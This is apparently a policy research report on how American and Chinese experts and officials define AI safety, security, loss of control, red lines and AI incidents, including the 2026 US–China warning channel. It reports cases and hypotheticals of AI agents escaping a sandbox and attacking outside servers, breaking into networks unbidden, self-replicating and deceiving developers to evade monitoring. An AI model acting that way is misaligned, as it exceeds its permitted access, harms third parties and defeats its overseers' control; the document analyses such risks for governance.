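Some of the most useful comparisons are of words that the two teams might not have thought to question, such as transparency. Brookings defines it as how much information is available to people about an AI system, including its training data, design and intended use. CISS says that people should be able to understand, explain and trust how a system works, but that transparency must not harm "national interests" or the interests of the parties involved.

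The CISS definition of transparency includes an exception for national security, so if a Chinese company refuses to disclose its training data on those grounds, Chinese experts can say that it has met the standard. By the American definition the company has been less transparent, whether or not it had a good reason. The practical difference may be smaller than the definitions suggest. American officials also withhold information about AI on national security grounds, though they would normally describe this as an exception to transparency, and they told reporters before Geneva that they would not discuss joint research on advanced AI.

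The table compares some of the other entries.

| Term | Brookings Institution | CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence |
| Decision point | A point in time and space when a commander or staff expects to make a key decision | The nearest Chinese idea is 定下决心, a commander's decision after receiving orders and judging the situation |
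| Reliability | Clear, well-defined uses, with testing of safety, security and effectiveness within them | Consistent performance as intended, with some resistance to attack and a fallback for serious problems |
| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output | People's ability to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system, with a human finally responsible |

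In the last row, Brookings has a separate term, AI governability, which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. CISS includes this ability in controllability (可控性). So when a Chinese expert asks for "controllable" AI, the closest American term may be "governable", even though the dictionary translation is "controllable".

### Catastrophic and existential risk

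The American experts define two kinds of extreme risk with numbers. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do at least one of the following:

- permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population
- immediately make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, though not necessarily for ever

An existential risk has the same percentages but applies to the whole world.

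For the United States, with about 340 million people, the first threshold is 68 million people permanently harmed, and for China it is about 280 million. An engineered disease that killed ten million Americans would be the worst disaster in the country's history but would not meet this threshold. In a country of one million people, an event that permanently harmed 200,000 would meet it.

The second threshold is much easier to reach, because the damage can be temporary. A blackout that disabled most of a country's infrastructure for a day could qualify, even if nobody died. Many people would call that a serious emergency rather than a "catastrophe".

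The Brookings definition of existential risk is also unusual. Philosophers and AI researchers generally use the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Under the Brookings definition, an event that permanently harmed about 1.6 billion people would be existential even if most of humanity were unharmed. A Chinese expert who dismisses extinction as science fiction might still take a risk of this size seriously. If the expert and an American colleague used the term without defining it, they could argue about the likelihood of two different events.

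Numbers make such misunderstandings easier to find, because readers can test a number against cases. But the teams could agree on 20% and still have no way of estimating how likely AI is to cause such harm.

### Loss of control and shikong

According to Li's paper for CISS, loss of control (失控, shikong) had no established Chinese definition in the context of AI. Chinese experts had still considered the danger, and had been using the word for years. Li quotes a passage from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 about an AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and competes with humanity for control.

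Li starts with the general meaning of control, which is the ability to keep something within bounds, assess it accurately and correct it. Loss of control is the absence of this ability. An AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

Brookings defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment and a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

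The second part of Li's definition is very close to the American one, but the first is much broader. Taken literally, it would include a delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address, even if anyone could switch it off, because the robot is not doing what its owners intended. The American experts would call this a malfunction. They treat misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control, while Li's first condition comes close to making misalignment a form of loss of control.

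Li adds two narrower categories from other Chinese documents. The first is behavioural loss of control, in which an AI agent departs from its planned course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The second is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this scenario, an AI model learns the relevant science from its training data, terrorists use the model to help them design or make a weapon, and existing controls on such weapons stop working.

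In this second case the AI may do exactly what its user asks. American experts would normally call it misuse, because people have lost control of dangerous knowledge but not of the AI. The Chinese phrase is natural because shikong, like anquan, can follow various nouns, and the noun specifies what is out of control. So replacing anquan with shikong would not remove every ambiguity. A Chinese delegate who proposes talks on AI shikong might want to discuss terrorists as well as AI systems that are out of control.

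Chinese experts also use a separate word, 滥用 (lanyong, "misuse"), for the same danger. In February 2026, a few weeks after Li's paper appeared, CISS held meetings in Munich with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Participants in both meetings discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups. In March, CISS published a Chinese report on the subject, with lanyong in the title and a chapter by Li on how governments can reduce the risk at home. Chinese experts can therefore discuss the danger without using shikong as broadly as the glossary does.

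### A legal test for controlling AI

Li also suggests adapting two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group, by replacing the group with an AI system. A state has "overall control" of a group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question.

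A company might train an AI agent, give it access to a computer network and tell it to find information about a competitor. The agent might then break into the competitor's servers without being told to. Under the proposal, the company probably has overall control of the agent, because it set up and equipped it, but it does not have effective control of the break-in, because it never ordered one.

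This could help lawyers decide who is responsible, which was the tests' original purpose. The tests are less helpful for deciding whether an AI is out of control. An engineer needs to know whether the company can stop the agent now, and neither test covers that. A company that ordered the break-in would meet the stricter test even if it could no longer stop the agent.

The two teams could start a joint definition with the part they already agree on, which is people being unable to effectively oversee an AI system or intervene in what it does. They would have to leave out weapons knowledge and ordinary malfunctions, or list them separately. The result would be narrower than Li's definition, but each side would know what the other was promising to discuss.

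### The missing entry for anquan

The American list has no entry for safety, security or AI safety. The words appear in other entries, including the one on reliability, but the experts do not explain the difference between them. In the first Chinese list, anquan occurs in passages on weapons, data, society and technical standards, but neither the list nor Li defines it. The nine terms that Brookings defined in March 2025 do not include safety or security. Both sides defined nine terms from the same exchange, so Part I of the Chinese risk glossary very probably has no entry for anquan.

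One possible reason is that the first lists were mainly military, and defence specialists might not have thought of an everyday word as a technical term. This explanation works less well for 2025, when the subject was AI risk.

Another possibility is that the experts worked largely from English terms. In its entries for "chain of command" and "decision point", CISS explains that Chinese has no exact equivalent and offers the nearest one, which suggests that the headings came from American military English. Experts who started from English could easily miss a problem that appears only when two English words become one Chinese word in translation.

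The teams may also have avoided defining anquan because it was sensitive. To define it fully, the Chinese experts would have had to mention political security and the Party, and the Americans might have had to explain why their government treats chip controls as a national security matter. But the teams defined strategic stability, which is at least as sensitive for two nuclear powers.

The first lists also omit important terms other than anquan. Neither defines artificial general intelligence, although Ryan Hass, who moderated the webinar, said that the Chinese team had been more sceptical than the Americans about when or whether it would arrive. The American list also lacks entries for misuse and alignment. With so many gaps, limited time and the participants' interests could explain the absence of anquan as well as deliberate avoidance could. No participant has publicly given a reason.

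The omission makes the glossaries less useful to the two governments. A negotiator can look up what Chinese experts mean by "loss of control" but not what they mean by anquan, which appears in the names of most Chinese AI policies and is likely to appear in the title of an agenda. An entry could list the main uses of anquan, with the narrower Chinese term for each, and include a request that drafters say which use they intend. It would not need to settle on one meaning.

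### An agreed statement about anquan

In their October 2025 agreement, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, participants in the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy wrote that the two countries use "safety" differently and that 安全 "does not map cleanly onto" American ideas of AI security. This is unusually good evidence of a language problem because both delegations accepted the wording.

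The delegations agreed that the two sides' usage differed, but the text describes only American usage and does not define anquan. According to the text, Americans use "AI security" mainly to refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. Many American engineers would instead put loss of control under safety and would expect AI security to include the protection of model weights.

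They recommended that both governments try harder to find common ground on "AI safety and security". They also suggested making the two countries' methods of testing AI compatible, which they thought more realistic in the near term than adopting uniform standards. Compatible tests could avoid part of the vocabulary problem. If laboratories in both countries used the same test for whether a model helps with a cyberattack, they could compare results even if one called it a safety test and the other a security test.

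The Brookings–Tsinghua teams did something similar with scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the dialogue, described inventing accidents that could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own government. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. People who disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon may still agree on what to do when one attacks the wrong target.

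International standards can also provide common definitions, because engineers from many countries negotiate a single text. For its entry on the life cycle of an AI system, CISS used a definition from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terms, which a Chinese government-backed white paper had already adopted. But standards committees mostly deal with technical terms and are unlikely to decide whether export controls belong under AI security. American officials have also written a list of AI terms with the European Union, but there is no comparable official list with China.

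### Have officials used the glossaries?

There is little public evidence that officials have used the AI glossaries. The first ones came out three months after the Geneva talks, so the delegates could not have consulted the published versions, although they might have seen drafts. Brookings had hoped that official and unofficial talks would inform each other. When the two governments agreed on new talks in May 2026, Xiao and colleagues listed the glossaries among the results of the Track II dialogue, but did not report that any official had used them.

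Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to fund the dialogue, made a much stronger claim in the webinar, saying that the progress Biden and Xi had made on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is doubtful because Brookings reported in April 2024, four months before either glossary appeared, that the teams already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had taken this position in 2022, and neither glossary has an entry on the subject.

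Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said more cautiously that the two teams had found common ground on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. This leaves open whether the officials got the idea from the dialogue. Kahl had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, and CISS's working group included experts from a Chinese military university, so members of both teams had contacts in government. They could have told those contacts in conversation what they had learned about the other side's terms, without leaving any public record.

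## Joint statements by scientists that name specific dangers

Experts can also avoid the ambiguity of anquan by describing what an AI system must not do instead of using the word. A rule against AI systems copying themselves without permission means much the same in Chinese and English, whether the reader considers it a matter of safety or security. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have used this method more than other US–China forums, most clearly in a list of five "red lines" in March 2024. But their statements still contain anquan, and a few of the translations change what the signatories appear to promise.

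### Five meetings

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The signatory counts below come from the lists on the IDAIS website.

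| Place | Dates | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | 19 | Unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | Red lines for AI systems |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | Deception by AI systems, and human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

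Each statement exists in English and Chinese, but the two versions do not have equal standing. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) presents the English text of the Venice statement as the original and the Chinese as an official translation. The institute labeled the two versions of the London statement the same way. The scientists therefore seem to have settled their wording in English.

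### The red lines of March 2024

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. All but the last of the Chinese terms in the table come from the dialogues' other statements, which use them for the same or a closely related danger. The last comes from a Chinese news report on the Shanghai meeting. None of the terms contains anquan.

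| Red line | Related Chinese term | Could it be a national security demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance | 副本 (copies) | Hardly, though it could look like a brake on the country that is behind |
| Acting to "unduly increase its power and influence" | 脱离人类的控制 (escape human control) | Possibly, depending on who decides what is undue |
| Substantially helping "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention | 大规模杀伤性武器 (weapons of mass destruction) | Yes |
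| Carrying out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | 网络攻击 (cyberattack) | Yes |
| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about the other four | 欺瞒 (deceive) | Hardly |

In the first, second and fifth red lines, the AI system itself is the danger. It would be hard for a Chinese official to turn these into a complaint about chip exports, or for an American official to turn them into one about the Chinese army. The limit on self-improvement is the most open to suspicion, because many Chinese policy advisers see falling behind in technology as a threat to anquan in its own right.

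The weapons red line is about national security even though it names a specific danger. An American official could cite it to defend export controls, arguing that fewer chips mean fewer models capable of helping with weapons. Because the word "actors" includes governments, the red line, taken literally, would also bar American and Chinese laboratories from using AI to design better nuclear warheads. Neither government has offered to accept such a ban.

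The fourth red line covers only what an AI system does "autonomously". A system that picks a target and breaks in without help crosses the line, but one that a military hacker directs step by step against a target the hacker chose arguably does not. The scientists do not explain what harm is "equivalent" to a financial loss, so it is unclear whether the line covers spying that steals secrets but costs the victim no money.

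Researchers can test for behaviour described this precisely. *AI crosses 'red line' after learning to replicate itself* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in January 2025 that an AI system had copied itself without human help. People could still argue about whether such a system has crossed the scientists' line, because a researcher who tells a model to copy itself has arguably given approval. But the statement rules out being *able* to copy without approval, and a successful test is evidence of that ability. The disagreement would be fairly narrow, and the participants could settle it by changing a few words in the statement. Designing a test for whether a system is anquan would be much harder.

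### Where anquan remains

The English text of the first statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says that advanced systems must withstand "malicious actors and rare failure modes". The Chinese version has 恶意攻击及罕见的故障模式 ("malicious attacks and rare failure modes"). The English covers both security and safety here without using either word, and the Chinese does so without using *anquan*.

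The same statement calls for independent audits of companies' "information security and model safety". In Chinese this becomes 信息安全和模型安全, which uses anquan for both "security" and "safety". 信息安全 is the standard term for information security, so its meaning is clear. 模型安全 could refer to how a model behaves or to how well its developer protects it from theft, so a Chinese auditor might reasonably check security without checking the model's behavior.

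The scientists also used the general word when they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on AI safety, or 人工智能安全 in the Chinese text. A Chinese company that builds filters for forbidden political content could count that work towards that share, since its regulators list such content as an anquan risk.

The Venice statement contains more examples. In one, the English version proposes "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods", meaning ways for countries to check each other's claims without exposing secrets. The Chinese for "secure verification methods", 安全验证方法, can be read just as naturally as "methods for verifying safety". A Chinese reader who took it that way would have no reason to suspect that the English means something else.

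The English text also calls for a "safety case" from developers, which it defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that a system's design is safe. The Chinese text first describes this as a highly credible argument for a model's anquan. Later it uses both 安全案例, a literal translation that could suggest an example from practice, and 安全报告 (anquan report). A Chinese company trying to comply might think it had to produce several documents.

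The translation of "global public good" improved between the two statements. The 2023 Chinese version called AI safety a common interest (共同利益), a phrase that suggests shared benefit but not that anyone should pay for it. The Venice version uses 公共产品 (public good), the economists' term for something everyone can use, which countries therefore tend to underfund.

In Venice the scientists also asked governments to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. The Chinese text makes the same distinction, so a Chinese reader can tell that anquan here does not include that rivalry, even though the statement doesn't define the word.

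The title of the Shanghai statement does not use the word *anquan*. It calls instead for the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems (对齐与人类控制). Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes a shift from preventing misuse in the Beijing statement to alignment and control in the Shanghai one. This description is incomplete, because three of the five red lines in the Beijing statement concern what AI systems do of their own accord. An official who read only such a summary would miss most of what made the red lines specific.

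### Terrorists, criminals and contractors

At the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the participants turned to the threat of people outside government using AI to attack computer networks or create dangerous germs. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives both versions of the statement. In it, the scientists predict that groups with very few resources will acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They want governments to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a developer would have to test a model before releasing it and, if necessary, delay the release.

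In English, the scientists warn of risks to critical infrastructure and "national security". The Chinese version says 国家安全系统, "national security systems", which suggests defence computers and similar targets and excludes political security. But the institute's Chinese summary, higher on the same page, omits "systems", leaving the broader term "national security".

Biologists have the same problem with anquan as AI specialists. "Biosafety" means preventing laboratory accidents, and "biosecurity" means keeping germs from people who would use them to do harm. The Chinese statement uses 生物安全 for both, but readers can tell them apart because one use refers to the numbered safety levels of laboratories and the other to regions with weak defences against attack.

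The footnotes that define "non-state actors" differ more seriously. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese one covers anyone acting without government authorisation, for motives such as ideology or money. A private company that hacks foreign networks under a government contract fits the English definition but not the Chinese one, because it has government authorisation. Any agreement on sharing information about attackers would have to specify whether such companies count as non-state actors, and clarifying the meaning of anquan would not help with this.

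The translators also changed the figures. The English ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). The translators probably made a mistake with Chinese counting units, which go up in steps of ten thousand, but the mismatch shows that nobody compared the two texts line by line.

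### Dangers the statements leave out

In these texts, the scientists do not ask either government to give up mass surveillance or censorship, and they take no position on American chip controls. In the Venice statement, the scientists suggest that mechanisms built into AI chips could one day help countries verify agreements. They present these mechanisms as a technical tool, though a Chinese official might worry about foreign control over imported chips.

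Other groups list a broader range of dangers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes systematic human rights violations and mass unemployment among the dangers of AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has sections on military escalation and on human rights and justice. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, as published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, condemns terrorists' misuse of AI, as the scientists do. It also opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

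The scientists probably agreed so readily partly because they left these subjects out. A Chinese signatory could not easily have endorsed a red line on state surveillance. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and the red lines.

The London statement is narrower still. By 2026 the scientists were concentrating on attackers whom both governments regard as enemies, rather than on what the governments might do themselves. Even this subject leaves room for disagreement, and CISS's March 2026 report on misuse by non-state groups has a chapter on differences in how people perceive the risk.

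### From scientists to officials

These signatories read much of the same research and chose to take part, so their agreement is weak evidence of what officials think. In September 2026, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* reported that the US and Chinese governments each saw the other as the problem.

However, the Chinese signatories are closer to government than the word "scientists" suggests. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, both signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Shanghai signatories also included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

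After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The announcement does not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

Supporters of the method can reply that the statements can be useful without reflecting official opinion, because they give diplomats wording that experts from both countries have already accepted. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, made a similar case at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when he urged ministers to broker agreement on international red lines.

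Chinese official texts describe some of the same behaviour. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out six months after the Beijing meeting. Version 2.0 has a passage on AI that copies itself and competes for control, which is close to the first two red lines. The committee that wrote the framework may have taken such ideas from the scientists, or both may have drawn on the same research.

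Another possible case is a set of industry commitments launched in July 2025, a day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. The academy where Wei and Hu work led the launch, and the commitments added the prevention of frontier AI risks to the pledge of December 2024. The Chinese technology site IT Home published the text in Chinese and English. Some of the same people were involved in both the dialogue and the commitments, but one day is too short for the statement to have shaped the commitments, unless drafts had circulated earlier. The commitments' title also returns to the general word 安全, translated as "security and safety".

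None of this proves that a government took a sentence from the scientists. The closest that naming specific dangers has come to success is the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024, which is as specific as the scientists' statements. Officials have since used less specific language. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed notification system for AI incidents "threatening national security", a broad category that each government could interpret differently.

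### Advice on topics for Track II dialogues

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams 2024) advises organisers on what American and Chinese experts can discuss without giving away secrets. The safer topics it lists include new red lines and the details of what it means to comply with the existing ones. Much of the remaining ambiguity is in those details, which depend on the meaning of words such as "unduly" and "autonomously".

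They also recommend discussing in detail how an AI accident or misuse might lead to catastrophe. For example, participants could work through a specific way in which a system comes to pursue the wrong goal. This would let each side check that the other has the same danger in mind.

But naming specific dangers can reveal, or seem to reveal, what unreleased models can do. If several American participants keep returning to AI-designed biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. Guest and Williams therefore suggest relying on published research. Some vague language may thus have an innocent explanation. An expert who says "AI safety risks" may know exactly which risk is meant but be unwilling to reveal why it has become urgent.

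The term "safety research" needs the same care. Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful, including to an army, so offering to share safety methods may amount to offering to share capabilities. Guest and Williams prefer topics where this side effect is smaller, such as preventing AI systems from seeking power or detecting when they behave abnormally. If an agenda listed these topics by name, both delegations would know which experts to send. Guest and Williams are unsure whether American export controls on China belong on the agenda.

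The dialogues in Beijing and Venice offer a model for whom to include. The scientists spent the first day on technical discussion and met officials or other policymakers on the second, so the policymakers began with a list of named dangers that they could accept or reject one at a time.

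## Deciding what counts as an AI incident for the US–China warning channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of "AI incidents", but they have not published a definition of the term. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also leave open who will staff the channel and what either government should do after an alert. The agreed wording does not use the word anquan, but an official deciding whether to send a warning still has to know whether the channel is for accidents, attacks or threats to the state.

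### From Beijing to New York

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol with a security aim when Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May. Domino Theory reports that Bessent said it was meant "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue and spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. The ministry did not mention non-state actors.

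Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to happen. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Their September accord does not define any terms.

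The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during eight hours of trade talks. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for any situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI", as quoted in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence on AI and did not mention incidents or notification.

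Four days later China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry needed the qualification because the two governments had already met in Geneva in 2024. The wording also shows that trade officials were in charge. They might be expected to raise chips, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips were not on the agenda, according to Wang Zhiyuan, a blogger whose commentary appeared on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

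### The September accord

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House | Chinese government, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
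| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than people, so the channel, read literally, could exclude a criminal's use of an ordinary chatbot. The White House probably did not intend this, since it was using the term for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese government, however, kept "AI" in its own text.

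The phrase "risks and benefits" lets each side raise its own priorities. An American can discuss dangerous models under "risks", and a Chinese official can discuss access to technology under "benefits".

Neither version describes the incidents as matters of safety or security. Journalists supplied the missing word themselves, as CBS News did in its headline.

### Chinese words for "incident"

The Chinese text of the accord, which Wang quotes, provides for a channel for 人工智能事件, using the general word shijian (事件). Other Chinese texts about the channel, or about AI incidents in general, use different words.

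| Chinese | Pronunciation | Usual English | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 事件 | shijian | event, incident | The accord |
| 严重事件 | yanzhong shijian | serious incident | A Chinese report of a speech by Bessent |
| 突发事件 | tufa shijian | emergency, sudden incident | A journalist's question to the foreign ministry |
| 事故 | shigu | accident | The Chinese version of an article by Xiao Qian of CISS |
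| 安全事件 | anquan shijian | safety incident or security incident | Wang's description of what Bessent announced |

Shijian can describe an event with any kind of cause, including a robbery, a power failure or a diplomatic quarrel. A shigu is something that goes wrong without anyone intending it, such as a car crash or a leak at a nuclear plant. If the accord had used shigu, a Chinese official could reasonably have said that the theft of a model's weights was outside its scope.

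Xiao's article, written in English, refers to a growing number of "incidents" involving frontier AI systems, which could include attacks. The Chinese version on the CISS website uses the word shigu, so a Chinese reader would think mainly of malfunctions.

China's Emergency Response Law uses the journalist's phrase, tufa shijian, for sudden events that need an emergency response. It divides them into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "societal anquan" events. The last category includes terrorist attacks and riots. The phrase comes from a question that Sputnik's Chinese service reported in September, so it is not evidence of how the ministry understands the channel.

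The drafters used shijian alone, which avoids the choice between safety and security that anquan shijian would bring back. But shijian is the broadest word available, so they still need another way to exclude minor incidents.

### Bessent's speech and the November round

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They were also setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

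Non-state actors, Bessent's main subject in May, do not appear in these aims. Pre-release testing can reveal both malfunctions and abilities that criminals might misuse, but human control is a safety aim. The emphasis had therefore moved towards what American researchers mean by AI safety, although he did not use the term in the passages reporters quoted. He may have added to the agenda rather than replaced it.

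According to EconoTimes' paraphrase of the speech, the channel was to carry warnings of a serious incident involving a government's own "SI models". Sputnik's Chinese-language report uses a broader phrase, serious incidents "related to AI" (人工智能相关的严重事件). If hackers used a Chinese open-source model to attack an American bank, Washington could send a warning under Sputnik's wording. Under EconoTimes' paraphrase, the duty to warn would more naturally fall on Beijing, which might know nothing about the attack.

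As of early December, there is no clear public confirmation that the round planned for November took place. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. On 20 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents' discussion does not confirm that the two delegations held a working session.

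The old translation problem also appeared in news from Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in its headline, but the line below says Xi called on both countries to address "AI security risks". Xi very probably said anquan, which can mean either.

### How the law defines an incident in California and China

Both countries already have rules that tell companies when to report an incident, and officials could borrow from them.

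California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
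- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

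The first item is a security breach, but the law calls it a safety incident. English-speaking legislators have thus used "safety" almost as broadly as Chinese speakers use anquan. The item covers only thefts that lead to death or injury, so a spy who copied the weights of the best American model and merely stored them would not have caused a critical safety incident.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, define a wangluo anquan shijian (网络安全事件) as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications on them, and has negative effects on the state, society or the economy. English speakers call this a "cybersecurity incident", but the cause can be a human error, a software fault or a natural disaster as well as an attack.

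The two laws also require different organisations to report, the model's developer in California and the operator of the damaged network in China. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital might have to report the break-in without knowing that an AI was responsible. The American developer might know what its agent had done but have no duty to report it under SB 53 if nobody was hurt.

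The reporting deadlines also differ widely. Chinese operators of critical infrastructure have at most an hour to report a fairly serious incident, and most other operators have four hours. A Californian developer has 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the warning channel relied on Californian reports, warnings could arrive two weeks late.

Neither law binds the two governments in their dealings with each other, and SB 53 is a California state law. They show only what officials in each country are used to counting as an incident.

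### Four events

The table applies four readings of "incident" to four events. The answers are inferences from how each side uses its terms, because neither government has published its own answers.

| Event | AI safety, strict sense | AI security | National security, usual American sense | Guojia anquan, broad Chinese sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes a test and attacks foreign computers | Warn | Disputed, because no person is attacking | Warn if the targets are important | Warn if the targets are important |
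| Someone steals the weights of a leading model | No warning | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a power grid | No warning | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| A chatbot spreads banned political content | No warning | No warning | No warning | Possibly warn |

**The escaped agent.** Wang writes that in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained private data. Xiao adds that an open-source Chinese model reportedly helped contain the incident. EconoTimes reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service.

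Both cases are AI safety incidents in the strict sense, and both involved other organisations' computers. Neither clearly reached the "national security level" that Bessent described in New York as the threshold. If the same agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would probably have thought the incident met that threshold, whatever the agents took. They might also have suspected American spies, so an early warning would help most in such a case.

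The theft of the weights fits Bessent's aim in May better than any of the other events. Chinese ministries have a similar worry. By November they had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

The two governments could agree that a theft counts as an incident and still not report one. If American officials suspected that the thief worked for China, they would reveal to China by sending a warning that they had noticed the theft. They would be more willing to send one if they knew that the thief was a criminal gang.

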